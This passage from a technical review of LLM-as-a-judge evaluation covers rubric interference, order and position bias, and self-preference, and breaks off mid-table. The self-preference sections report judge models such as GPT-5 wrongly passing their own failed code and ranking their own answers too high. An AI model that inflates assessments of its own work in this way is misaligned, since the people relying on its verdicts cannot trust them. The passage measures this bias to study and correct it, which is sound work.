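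$$M(c,R)[r] = M(c,R')[r]$$

for any two lists $R$ and $R'$ that both contain $r$. In other words, the verdict on whether an answer warns about bleeding should be the same whether the judge also has to check its spelling or not.

The paper tests this with four operations, which all leave the conversation and the criterion unchanged:

| Operation | Change to the request | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
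| Expansion | From one criterion to the full list | Verdict in a separate call and in a joint call |
| Subsetting | From a short list to a longer one that contains it | Verdict under each list |
| Reordering | Same criteria in a different order | Verdict under each order |
| Noise injection | Added criteria from unrelated conversations | Verdict before and after |

(The next section deals with order.)

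Interference and halo can occur together, but halo makes scores more alike, whereas interference can also push them apart. In one example from the paper, Qwen3-14B judged an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics. In separate calls, it gave 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability. In a joint call, comprehension rose to 4 and factuality fell to 2. The total was 10 both times, so neither change was visible from the total alone.

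Qwen3-32B, the largest judge in the study, checked HealthBench answers against up to ten of the doctors' yes-or-no criteria, either together in one call or in separate calls. The two methods gave the same verdict 88.7% of the time, but they agreed on every criterion in only 36% of conversations.

The two figures are compatible because a single changed verdict is enough to spoil an exact match. If each of ten verdicts has an independent 88.7% chance of staying the same, the chance that all ten do is

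$$0.887^{10} \approx 0.30$$

On average, only about one verdict in ten changes, but about 70% of ten-item checklists would contain at least one change. The paper's results for shorter lists follow this rule closely:

| Criteria in the list | Agreement on single verdicts | Exact match if changes are independent | Observed exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 4 | 88.2% | 61% | 60% |
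| 8 | 88.4% | 37% | 35% |

Longer lists of criteria mostly added more verdicts that could change here, without making each one much less stable. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, individual verdicts became less stable as well. The average difference between joint and separate scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

The 36% figure is uncertain. The paper reserved a tenth of its 500 HealthBench conversations for testing, so 36% probably means 18 out of 50, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. It is also unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the other criteria. The judges repeated their verdicts at least 98% of the time when only the random seed changed, which rules out ordinary sampling noise. But rephrasing the instructions might also flip a borderline verdict, and a test with harmless rewordings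 would show how often that happens.

In a comparison of training methods, the direction of the score changes between the two formats matters more than their number. Qwen3-32B's total scores on ResearchQA correlated at 0.91 between the formats, although only 31% of the totals were identical. The changes will largely cancel out over a whole benchmark unless they favour one method. That could happen if, for example, a long list of criteria makes the judge more lenient towards long answers and one method produces longer answers.

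### Training a judge to ignore the other criteria

The same paper proposes a remedy called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which trains a judge to reason in a joint call as it would in separate calls. The judge first writes a joint evaluation, and a program splits it into one piece of analysis for each criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each piece with only the matching criterion in its prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards those of the copy, and a second training term preserves the output format. Training also shuffles the criteria and sometimes adds irrelevant ones, so that the judge learns to ignore both changes.

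The results varied by judge and dataset. Each cell gives the share of conversations with fully matching verdicts before and after training:

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22%, 34% | 22%, 59% | 41%, 52% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34%, 38% | 23%, 52% | 41%, 55% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36%, 36% | 25%, 42% | 41%, 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8%, 18% | 12%, 34% | 24%, 41% |

SARA helped in every case except Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where initial agreement was highest. Agreement on single verdicts there fell from 88.7% to 88.1%. The paper suggests that this judge had little room to improve and that yes-or-no verdicts give a coarser training signal than scores.

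In ten ResearchQA conversations, Qwen3-14B's attention patterns showed that its analysis of later criteria drew heavily on what it had written about earlier ones. After training, the average attention between the analyses of different criteria fell by 64%. The sample is small, but the pattern is consistent with a judge in a joint call partly responding to its own earlier text.

Most alignment teams can't use the method directly, because it requires access to the judge's weights and many benchmarks use commercial models. It was also less effective for judges that reason at length before they answer. With such reasoning, the method raised Qwen3-14B's exact match on ResearchQA only from 22% to 29%. Reasoning alone didn't fix the problem either, since the untrained judge's exact match was almost the same with and without it.

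SARA treats the verdicts from separate calls as the standard, but agreement with them doesn't show that a verdict is accurate. A judge that always answered "criterion met" would be perfectly consistent across joint and separate calls but useless for evaluation. *Mitigating Rubric Interference* compared verdicts on HealthBench with those of GPT-4.1. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 on 77.3% of verdicts in joint calls and 72.9% in separate calls, so the supposedly contaminated joint verdicts were better by this measure. Training made its joint and separate verdicts more consistent with each other but lowered their agreement with GPT-4.1 to 73.1% and 70.6%, respectively. For Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, training improved agreement with GPT-4.1 in joint calls.

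GPT-4.1 is also a language model and can make mistakes, so this doesn't prove that joint calls are more accurate. The paper acknowledges that related criteria may sometimes give a judge useful context. If one criterion asks whether an answer mentions bleeding and another asks whether it explains how serious the risk is, a judge that sees both may interpret each better. A later section compares joint and separate calls with human judgments.

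### How many findings are in five criteria?

Correlated scores carry less information than their number suggests. If $k$ scores have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2(1+(k-1)r)/k$. The average of $n$ independent scores would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of criteria:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}$$

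When estimating an average, scores on five criteria with correlations of 0.9 are worth 5/4.6, or about 1.1, independent scores. Feuer and colleagues reported criterion correlations above 0.93 for Arena-Hard, which would make this number slightly lower if they apply to single verdicts.

The correlation to use here comes from the differences between the two models. On each prompt, a researcher subtracts one copy's score from the other's on every criterion, then checks how strongly these differences rise and fall together across prompts. This also determines how easily luck can produce a clean sweep. Suppose two copies are equally good and the random errors in their average differences follow a normal distribution:

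| Correlation between the differences | Effective number of criteria | Chance that copy A leads on all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 17% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 35% |

With a correlation of 0.9, one copy or the other will lead on all five criteria about 70% of the time, although neither is better. Adding prompts makes the leads smaller but not less frequent, because it doesn't change the correlation. Leading on all five criteria is therefore weak evidence by itself, and even five statistically significant leads may reflect a single finding.

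A team can't use the formula to determine whether halo or real quality caused the correlation. A training method that teaches a model to check its work might improve correctness, completeness and honesty together. "Better on all five" would then be true, but it would describe one improvement, not five. If halo caused the correlation, the method may have improved only the quality that impressed the judge.

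A control criterion would help to separate these possibilities. If a method should have no effect on spelling, and people find no difference in spelling between the two copies' answers, the judge's spelling scores should be equal too. A higher spelling score for the copy that the judge prefers on other criteria would suggest halo. Another approach is to measure the qualities with different instruments, as Huang and colleagues did. Scores on their multiple-choice test don't depend on a general impression of a model's writing, so a gain in truthfulness on it can't be a side effect of more likeable answers.

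## Does the order of responses, score levels or criteria change the result?

Some of an LLM judge's verdicts and scores will usually change if a researcher swaps two responses, reverses the list of score levels or moves a criterion further down the prompt. Judging each pair in both orders corrects most of the distortion in pairwise comparisons, and averaging over a few orders helps with direct ratings. Order is most likely to change the result of a comparison between two training methods when the methods perform similarly and the judge sees only one order.

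### Swapping two responses

Suppose two fine-tuned copies of a model, X and Y, answer 100 prompts and a judge compares their responses. On 20 prompts the judge picks whichever response comes first. On the other 80 its verdict depends on the content, and X wins 44 of those to Y's 36. X's win rate then depends on the procedure:

| Procedure | Calculation | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | (44 + 20) / 100 | 64% |
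| X always second | 44 / 100 | 44% |
| Random order for each prompt | (44 + about 10) / 100 | about 54% |
| Both orders, conflicts count as half a win | (44 + 10) / 100 | 54% |
| Both orders, verdicts averaged | (64 + 44) / 200 | 54% |
| Both orders, conflicts discarded | 44 / 80 | 55% |

With a single fixed order, the team's choice of which copy to show first decides the winner. Shuffling the order requires no extra judge calls and is fair on average, but in this example the result would still vary by chance between roughly 50% and 58%. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) shuffled the order for every call when a judge ranked responses from five models. Depending on its position, a response ranked first 17.9% to 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected without position bias.

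Judging both orders takes twice as many calls but exposes the 20 conflicts, and researchers then need a rule for them. If X has $w$ consistent wins and $c$ conflicts on $n$ prompts, and there are no other ties, the two main rules give

$$\text{tie or average: } \frac{w + c/2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{discard: } \frac{w}{n-c}$$

The first rule moves the win rate towards 50%. The effect is small here because the copies are close. If X had won 72 of the 80 content-based verdicts, its win rate would be 82% under the first rule and 90% under the second. The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose method A beats a baseline on 56 prompts, loses on 24 and has 20 conflicts, while method B wins 68, loses 32 and has none. If the team discards conflicts, A leads by 70% to 68%, but if it counts them as ties, B leads by 68% to 66%.

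Calling conflicting verdicts from the two orders a tie stops being equivalent to averaging them when the judge can express degrees of preference. For her main analysis, Yorke converted Arena-Hard's five labels into numbers from −2 to 2, averaged the two orders and used the sign of the average to decide the result. A strong win in one order and a slight loss in the other average 0.5, which counts as a win. Under MT-Bench's rule, the same verdicts are a tie.

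*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas from language models, bases its ranking only on pairs where the judge picked the same winner in both orders. It reports the other pairs separately, because an average would hide which comparisons the judge couldn't settle. It also counts each pair once when calculating uncertainty. Two verdicts on the same pair aren't independent, so counting them separately would make the sample look twice as large as it is. Arena-Hard's 1,000 verdicts shouldn't be treated as independent either, because they come from 500 prompts.

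### How strong is position bias in current judges?

Zheng and colleagues documented position bias in 2023, and other studies of older judges found that swapping the responses changed 25% to 50% of verdicts, according to Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*. Some current judges do far better. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had judges compare 1,500 pairs from RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, and 350 from JudgeBench, where one response is objectively correct. The table shows how often a swap changed the preferred response:

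| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | JudgeBench pairs: always first, always second |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1, 2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% | 6, 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.4% | 8.7% | 14, 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 12.9% | 8, 37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 6.1% | 24.9% | 36, 48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7% | 26.3% | 82, 10 |

GPT-4.1, the default judge in Arena-Hard's code, strongly favoured the first response on JudgeBench, while Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned towards the second. GPT-OSS 120B picked the first response 48.2% of the time, but swapping the order of the responses changed a quarter of its verdicts. A near-even split between positions therefore does not show that a judge is consistent.

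The direction of the bias also depends on the task. On SummEval, a set of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 comparisons in which order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The judge picked whichever response came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in only one. On MT-Bench, Norman and colleagues found that the same model had only a slight preference for one position. Long texts can be especially difficult. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini gave contradictory verdicts on 78.7% of pairs in one dataset when the order was swapped.

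Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, with built-in reasoning switched off. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, yet one position won about 69% of its comparisons.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much a judge's verdicts vary over repeated runs when the order of responses also changes. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of responses 50 times, with the order shuffled between runs. The responses were deliberately close in quality, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. On average, 13.6% of runs differed from the most common verdict for their pair. For each judge, more than 20% of runs differed on 8 of the 29 pairs, and none differed on at least 8 others.

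That 13.6% includes both order effects and ordinary random variation. The main runs used a temperature of 1. At temperature 0, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan estimates that a majority vote needs 11 runs to match the 50-run verdict with 95% probability. But if all 11 runs used the same order, any position bias would remain.

Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, or 72%. This is weak evidence of position bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote response A in every pair and GPT-4o wrote response B, so the judge may have preferred its own answers, as Yagubyan acknowledges. If the order really was shuffled, each response came first about half the time, and a steady majority for A would reflect a preference for the response, not its position. The temperature-zero runs don't suggest a strong position effect either. A question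 decided only by position would have a flip rate of about 38% over ten shuffled runs, so with an average flip rate of 2.8%, at most about two of the 29 questions could have been decided that way.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that position bias matters most when responses are close in quality. GPT-6 Astra's low rates of position bias were measured on benchmarks where one response is known to be better, so they may not carry over to comparisons between two copies of one base model.

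### Scoring one criterion at a time

Asking about one criterion doesn't remove position bias if the judge still compares two responses. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) compares two dialogue systems on separate criteria and still judges every pair in both orders, with the same tie rule as MT-Bench.

The bias disappears when the judge rates each response alone, because there is no second response to swap. But the prompt may still list the possible scores, and in a joint call it also lists several criteria. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that the order of each list affects the scores. They tested six open-weight judges using chat questions from MT-Bench and Vicuna-Bench, short stories from HANNA and summaries from SummEval.

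Xu and colleagues first treated a five-point rubric as a multiple-choice question, in which the judge reads a description of each score and picks the one that fits. To separate the score from its position in the list, they used balanced permutation. They started with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and rotated it to get 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 and so on, then did the same with 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. This makes ten lists in which every score appears twice in every position. If the judge gives a response a 4 on all ten lists, it will pick each position twice. Without position bias, each position should therefore receive 20% of the choices, even if most responses deserve the same score.

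On SummEval, the shares for the first and last positions were:

| Judge | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

When scores are listed in the usual order from 1 to 5, a preference for the last option would tend to raise scores and a preference for the first would tend to lower them. The larger Gemma model had a stronger bias than the smaller one, so larger judges are not necessarily less biased. For five of the six judges, bias was lowest with three or five options and higher with two or nine, so yes-or-no criteria don't avoid the problem.

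The second experiment kept the score scale fixed and changed the order of the criteria in a joint call. HANNA has six criteria and SummEval has four, so testing six judges gave 60 judge-criterion pairs. In 58 of them, the score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list. Chance would produce about three such results at the 5% threshold. The average score gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points across judges and datasets, and the largest single gap was 0.80. Separate calls avoid this effect because each prompt has only one criterion, but the order of the score levels can still matter.

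The judges in the second experiment had to return scores without explanation, and Xu and colleagues tested none of the leading commercial models. Criterion order may affect judges less when they reason before scoring. In the score-level experiment, however, raising the GPT-OSS models' reasoning effort didn't reliably reduce the bias.

### Does the best response change?

Small shifts in scores can change which response ranks first. For each prompt in MT-Bench, Vicuna-Bench and SummEval, Xu and colleagues ranked four responses by their average score over the ten balanced lists, and again by their average over ten runs with the usual list. The top response differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. This experiment changed only the order of the score levels, not the order of the criteria.

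Some of these changes may come from breaking ties. At temperature zero, ten runs with the same list give nearly the same whole-number score each time, so four responses scored on a five-point scale will often tie for first place. Averaging over different lists can give fractional scores, which separate the tied responses. This could help explain why GPT-OSS-120B still changed its top choice on 21% to 38% of prompts despite having almost no overall preference for any position. Xu and colleagues attribute this result to variation on individual items, which could matter a great deal to a team that uses the judge to pick the best of several responses for training.

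### Why a few random orders are enough

Balanced permutation removes the average effect of position but doesn't always bring scores closer to human ratings. Compared with ten runs in the usual order, balancing significantly improved the correlation with human scores in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083. Ten random orders did about as well as ten balanced ones, with no significant difference in 10 of the 12 combinations.

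Averaging over random orders works because their errors partly cancel out. If each order adds an independent error, averaging over $K$ orders leaves about $1/K$ of the error variance. Ten orders remove 90% of it and three remove 67%, so three should provide about 74% of the benefit of ten, and five about 89%. Xu and colleagues' results were close to this: three orders gave 70% of the ten-order gain in correlation, and five gave 87%. Ten runs in the same order gave only 8%.

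Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, advise against listing score levels in a fully random order because it often made judges less accurate. For Qwen3-8B on Vicuna-Bench, a random order lowered the rank correlation with GPT-4.1's scores from 0.66 to 0.51. Listing the scores from 5 down to 1 improved accuracy in most cases for several judges, including GPT-4o. Their advice is compatible with Xu and colleagues' results, since averaging over several orders would reduce the harm that a single odd order can do.

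Changing the instructions was less effective. When Xu and colleagues told judges to ignore the order of the options, the bias barely changed. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

### When order effects cancel out

If the judge sees both orders, neither training method gets a systematic advantage from its position. But swapping can't recover a small difference in quality that position bias has hidden. If X was slightly better on all 20 prompts where the judge picked the first response in both orders, those prompts would count as ties and the result would understate X's lead.

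Comparing both methods with the same baseline in one fixed order is riskier. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) always shows the reference answer first. That is reasonable for measuring how much verdicts vary between identical runs, but it can distort a comparison of methods. Suppose the judge picks the first response whenever two are nearly equal, and method A produces more near-ties with the baseline than method B:

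| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear wins and losses | 36, 24 | 48, 42 |
| Near-ties | 40 | 10 |
| Win rate, baseline always first | 36% | 48% |
| Win rate, both orders | 56% | 53% |

With the fixed order, B appears to lead A by 12 points, but A leads by 3 points when the judge evaluates both orders. If both methods had the same number of near-ties, the fixed order would lower both win rates without changing the gap between them.

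The same reasoning applies to direct ratings. If the order of the criteria raises both copies' helpfulness scores by half a point, the difference between the copies stays the same. But the effect doesn't cancel when a team compares one criterion with another or sets a minimum score. On HANNA, Qwen3.5-9B scored engagement 0.52 points above its average when that criterion came first in the list and 0.25 points below when it came fourth. A shift of that size could make a model seem to trade one quality for another, or push it over a minimum standard. The effect also doesn't cancel if the two copies are scored with different orders, so a team that averages over several orders should use the same ones for both.

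## Do judges still favour their own outputs when they score one criterion at a time?

Many judges still favour their own outputs when they score one criterion at a time, even on criteria that a program can check. Pairwise comparison seems to produce the most self-preference, and separate calls for each criterion produce slightly more than a joint call. The amount of self-preference varies greatly between judges, and some are harsher on their own outputs than on other models' outputs. Judges can also favour related models and models trained on their outputs, so self-preference can affect which of two training methods appears better.

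### Why a high score for one's own answer isn't yet bias

In a test on medical questions, Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers. But the judges as a group also ranked its answers first, far ahead of the rest. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of pairings, yet ranked it higher than the other judges did. Self-preference is the part of a judge's preference for its own answers that their quality doesn't explain, so to measure it, researchers need a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge.

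Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the source of these figures, used the other judges as that measure. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then judged all eight answers to every question, without names and in shuffled order. It scored five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked the answers by overall clinical judgment. For each answer,

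$$\text{rank bias} = \text{average rank from the other judges} - \text{rank from its own judge}$$

If the other seven judges place an answer fourth on average and its own judge places it second, the bias is two places. Both ranks refer to the same answer, so writing good answers doesn't raise the figure. The average bias was 1.22 places out of a possible seven, and all eight judges had a positive one:

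| Judge | Own answer preferred | Rank bias | Score bias (0 to 5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 93.7% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 18.8% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The last column compares the average criterion score a model gave its own answers with the average the other judges gave them. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than the other judges did, although it ranked them more than two places too high. Terra probably gives everyone low scores, so measuring self-preference in criterion scores requires first subtracting each judge's general leniency.

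A judge that disagrees with the panel may also be right. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so they could not tell how much of GPT-5.6 Sol's three-place advantage was due to the quality of its answers.

*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate they receive from "gold judgments", the combined verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave its own a win rate of 52.3%. The gold judgments gave them 54.5%, so Qwen underrated its answers by 2.2 points, although the win rate it gave them was above 50%.

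Gold judgments are a rough standard. On 100 comparisons that people also judged, the gold and human judgments agreed 74 times and gave win rates of 66% and 63%, so a measured bias of two or three points means little. Very large values can also mislead. The 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had a measured bias of 41.7 points when compared with Llama-3.1-70B, but a model that small probably loses almost every comparison. If its gold win rate were 5%, a judge that chose at random would report 50% and appear to have a bias of 45 points without favouring either model.

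### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues avoided both problems by starting with criteria that a program could check, so the correct verdicts were known. Twelve models wrote responses and judged them. On IFEval, a test of instruction-following, a typical criterion is that the response contains no commas. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion is a test that the code has to pass.

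Their measure looks only at criteria that a response fails, and counts how often the judge wrongly passes it:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes}}$$

If a judge wrongly passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of those by unrelated models, the ratio is 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1. The denominator leaves out models from the judge's own family because, if the judge favoured them too, including them would hide its preference for its own outputs.

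On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but it failed just 32 criteria itself and wrongly passed seven of them, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. LiveCodeBench supplied many more failures, and there eight judges had ratios significantly above 1. Three of the twelve show how differently judges can behave:

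| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% (128 of 337) | 1.9% | 20.2 | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% (396 of 1,042) | 22.3% | 1.7 | 92% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6.3% (60 of 953) | 7.6% | 0.8 | 65% |

GPT-5 could be 97% accurate and still have a self-preference ratio of 20 because it rarely failed a test, which left few failures of its own to pass wrongly. It wrongly passed 128 of them, less than 0.2% of the nearly 70,000 verdicts used to calculate its accuracy. The ratio is also high because GPT-5 judged other models so accurately. Claude Haiku passed the same share of its own failures but a much larger share of other models' failures, so its ratio was lower. A less accurate judge can also show less self-preference, as Qwen3 235B did.

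The ratio of 20 has only a small effect on the final score. GPT-5's false passes add about 2.2 points to its own pass rate and about 0.4 to that of an average unrelated model. Its net advantage is under two points, before counting correct code that it wrongly failed. That advantage could still decide a close contest between two strong models.

Some of the ratio may reflect subtle mistakes rather than favouritism, because strong models tend to fail on hard problems, where any judge can miss the error. Pombal and colleagues compared GPT-5's verdicts on its own code and on another model's, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratio was 5.5 when the other model was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 when it was Qwen3 235B. This comparison controls for the difficulty of the test but not for how hard the error is to spot in each program. GPT-5 still seems to have favoured its own code, though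 probably by less than the original ratio suggests.

More reasoning didn't help on IFEval. GPT-5's ratio was 1.71 at low effort and 1.60 at high effort, with wide confidence intervals for both.

### Which format shows the most self-preference?

Pombal and colleagues ran all four judging formats on IFEval with the nine open-weight judges. The judges received the same criteria in every format. For direct rating, the judge returned the share of criteria met, such as 2/3, and for pairwise comparison it picked the response that better met the criteria.

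To compare formats that return different kinds of answers, the researchers converted all results into wins, ties and losses between two responses. They then measured how often a judge gave a response a tie or a win when it should have lost. Pairwise comparison showed significantly more self-preference than the other formats, while direct rating and per-criterion scoring showed similar levels. In separate calls, between 88% and 98% of the errors in a judge's own favour turned a loss into a tie, and the rest turned a loss into a win.

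Pombal and colleagues found that separate calls produced slightly more self-preference than joint calls in verdicts on individual criteria. They suggest that a narrow question makes it easier for a judge to excuse a failure, but they didn't test this. Separate calls seemed to reduce halo in the essay-scoring study, so using them may involve a small trade-off.

The medical study instead tested whether listing criteria in the prompt affects an overall ranking. For 100 of the questions, Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria and asked for a ranking on overall quality alone. The average bias was 1.26 places, about the same as the 1.22 with criteria. They conclude that rubric design is not an effective way to control self-preference, but they compared only one rubric with none, and the judge gave an overall ranking both times. The result is consistent with Pombal and colleagues' finding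 that direct rating and per-criterion scoring were similar, but the study did not test scoring criteria in separate calls.

### Criteria that need judgment

Helpfulness and honesty are harder to check than the use of commas, so Pombal and colleagues ran a more realistic test on HealthBench, where the criteria come from doctors. No program can supply the correct verdicts for these criteria, so they treated the majority vote of five judges, one from each model family, as correct.

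Six of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1, with GPT-5 the highest at 1.54. Four had ratios significantly below 1, including Llama 4 Maverick at 0.71, meaning they judged their own responses more harshly than other models'. The vote probably makes self-preference look smaller than it is, because each family's votes help set the standard for its own members. GPT-oss-120B, one of the five voters, had a ratio of 1.00, which rose to 1.26 when Pombal and colleagues left its family out of the vote.

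They also calculated how much each judge raised or lowered each model's score on the 100-point scale, after subtracting the judge's general leniency. When a judge compares itself with another model, its bias is the difference between these two shifts. GPT-5 raised its own score by 4.6 points and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 2.0, so the gap between them moved by only 2.6 points in GPT-5's favour. It lowered Gemma 3 27B's score by 2.6, so that gap moved by 7.3.

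Gemma 3 4B produced the two largest shifts, raising its own score by almost 11 points and lowering GPT-5's by 12.5. A judge this weak can overrate poor models because its errors pull all scores towards the middle. However, the two Llama models had lower scores than Gemma 3 4B, and it raised their scores by less than 2 points. It raised the scores of two larger models in its own family by 8.5 and 5.8 points, which looks more like family preference.

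Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference varies by topic. When a judge rated its own response on a criterion with the theme of communication, its odds of being too generous rose 6.5 times as much as on criteria without a theme, though the interval is very wide, from about 1.1 to 38. HealthBench also labels each criterion by the quality it measures, and communication quality showed no more self-preference than accuracy. The data therefore don't clearly show that self-preference is worse on subjective criteria. Criteria that describe a fault, such as giving unsafe advice, raised the odds of being too generous by an extra 8%.

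### Does a judge favour its relatives?

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour responses from their own model family, without showing any judge its own responses. They used four open-weight families, all several generations old. A judge from each family compared responses from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders.

The obvious measure is how much more often a judge picks its own family than the others. As with self-preference, this mixes up bias and quality. Awuni and colleagues write the support that judge $j$ gives to family $c$ as

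$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the general strength of family $c$ and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. Support is the average result of a comparison, with a win worth 100 points and a tie 50. Comparing families under one judge leaves $b_c$ in the result. Comparing judges on one family removes it:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Family preference | Obvious measure |
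|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 54.4 | 7.6 | 16 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 45.9 | 8.4 | 6 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 42.1 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 50.9 | 3.4 | 6 |

The last two columns come from unrounded values. The Qwen and Yi judges favour their own families equally. The obvious measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi neutral because Qwen writes better responses.

The average preference of 6.7 points may be an underestimate. These judges gave contradictory verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Those pairs are scored as ties, so any family preference on them doesn't count towards the average. On the consistent pairs alone, the average was 21.1 points, but those pairs aren't a representative sample.

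### Recognition, familiarity or shared mistakes?

A judge might favour its own outputs because it recognises them. Pombal and colleagues asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own responses that they recognised and 0.72 for those they didn't. The gap was smaller on HealthBench and not clear on IFEval. This is only a correlation, and judges may be more likely to claim a response as their own because they agree with it.

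The medical judges favoured their own outputs even when they weren't told who had written each answer. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 questions, the average bias fell by about 8%, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding the names hadn't reduced self-preference.

Judges may also favour their own outputs because the text is familiar, meaning that they assign it a high probability. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned about twice the probability per token to responses from their own family. When they added this difference to a regression that already controlled for quality and length, the coefficient for family preference fell by 61%. They warn against concluding that familiarity causes 61% of the effect, since shared training could make responses both more predictable and more appealing. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference on LiveCodeBench persisted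 among the most predictable quarter of responses, with a ratio of 1.48, but a judge's own responses may still be more predictable than the others in that quarter.

Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style and reported little change in meaning. Llama-3.1-8B's measured bias fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 3.3 to 1.4. This is the most direct evidence that wording affects the bias. However, if rewriting also made the two answers closer in quality, a judge that partly guesses would appear less biased for that reason alone.

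Shared mistakes may explain much of the result on code. A model that misreads a programming problem will write the wrong program and probably misread the problem again when judging it, so it can favour its own program without preferring its own style. Researchers could test this by giving the judge a correct solution, as Zheng and colleagues did for maths questions in MT-Bench. If self-preference then disappeared, the cause was probably a mistake about the problem. Similarly, on a medical or factual question, a model that holds a false belief could rate its own false answer as honest and accurate.

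### When the judge's family supplied the training data

A team comparing training methods usually doesn't ask a judge to rate its own outputs, but it may use the same model family to create the training data and judge the results. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this overlap in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and fine-tuned copies of the base models Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the fine-tuned copies in pairs.

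Suppose GPT-4o gives the copy trained on its answers a 60% win rate over the copy trained on Gemini's, while Gemini gives that same copy only 40%. If $W_{ii}$ is the win rate of copy $i$ according to the model that trained it, and $\bar W_i$ is its average win rate from both judges, the leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right)$$

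In the example, each copy gets 60% from its own teacher and 50% on average, so the score is 20%. The actual scores were:

| Teachers and judges | Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen-2.5-14B, Arena-Hard | Qwen-2.5-14B, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
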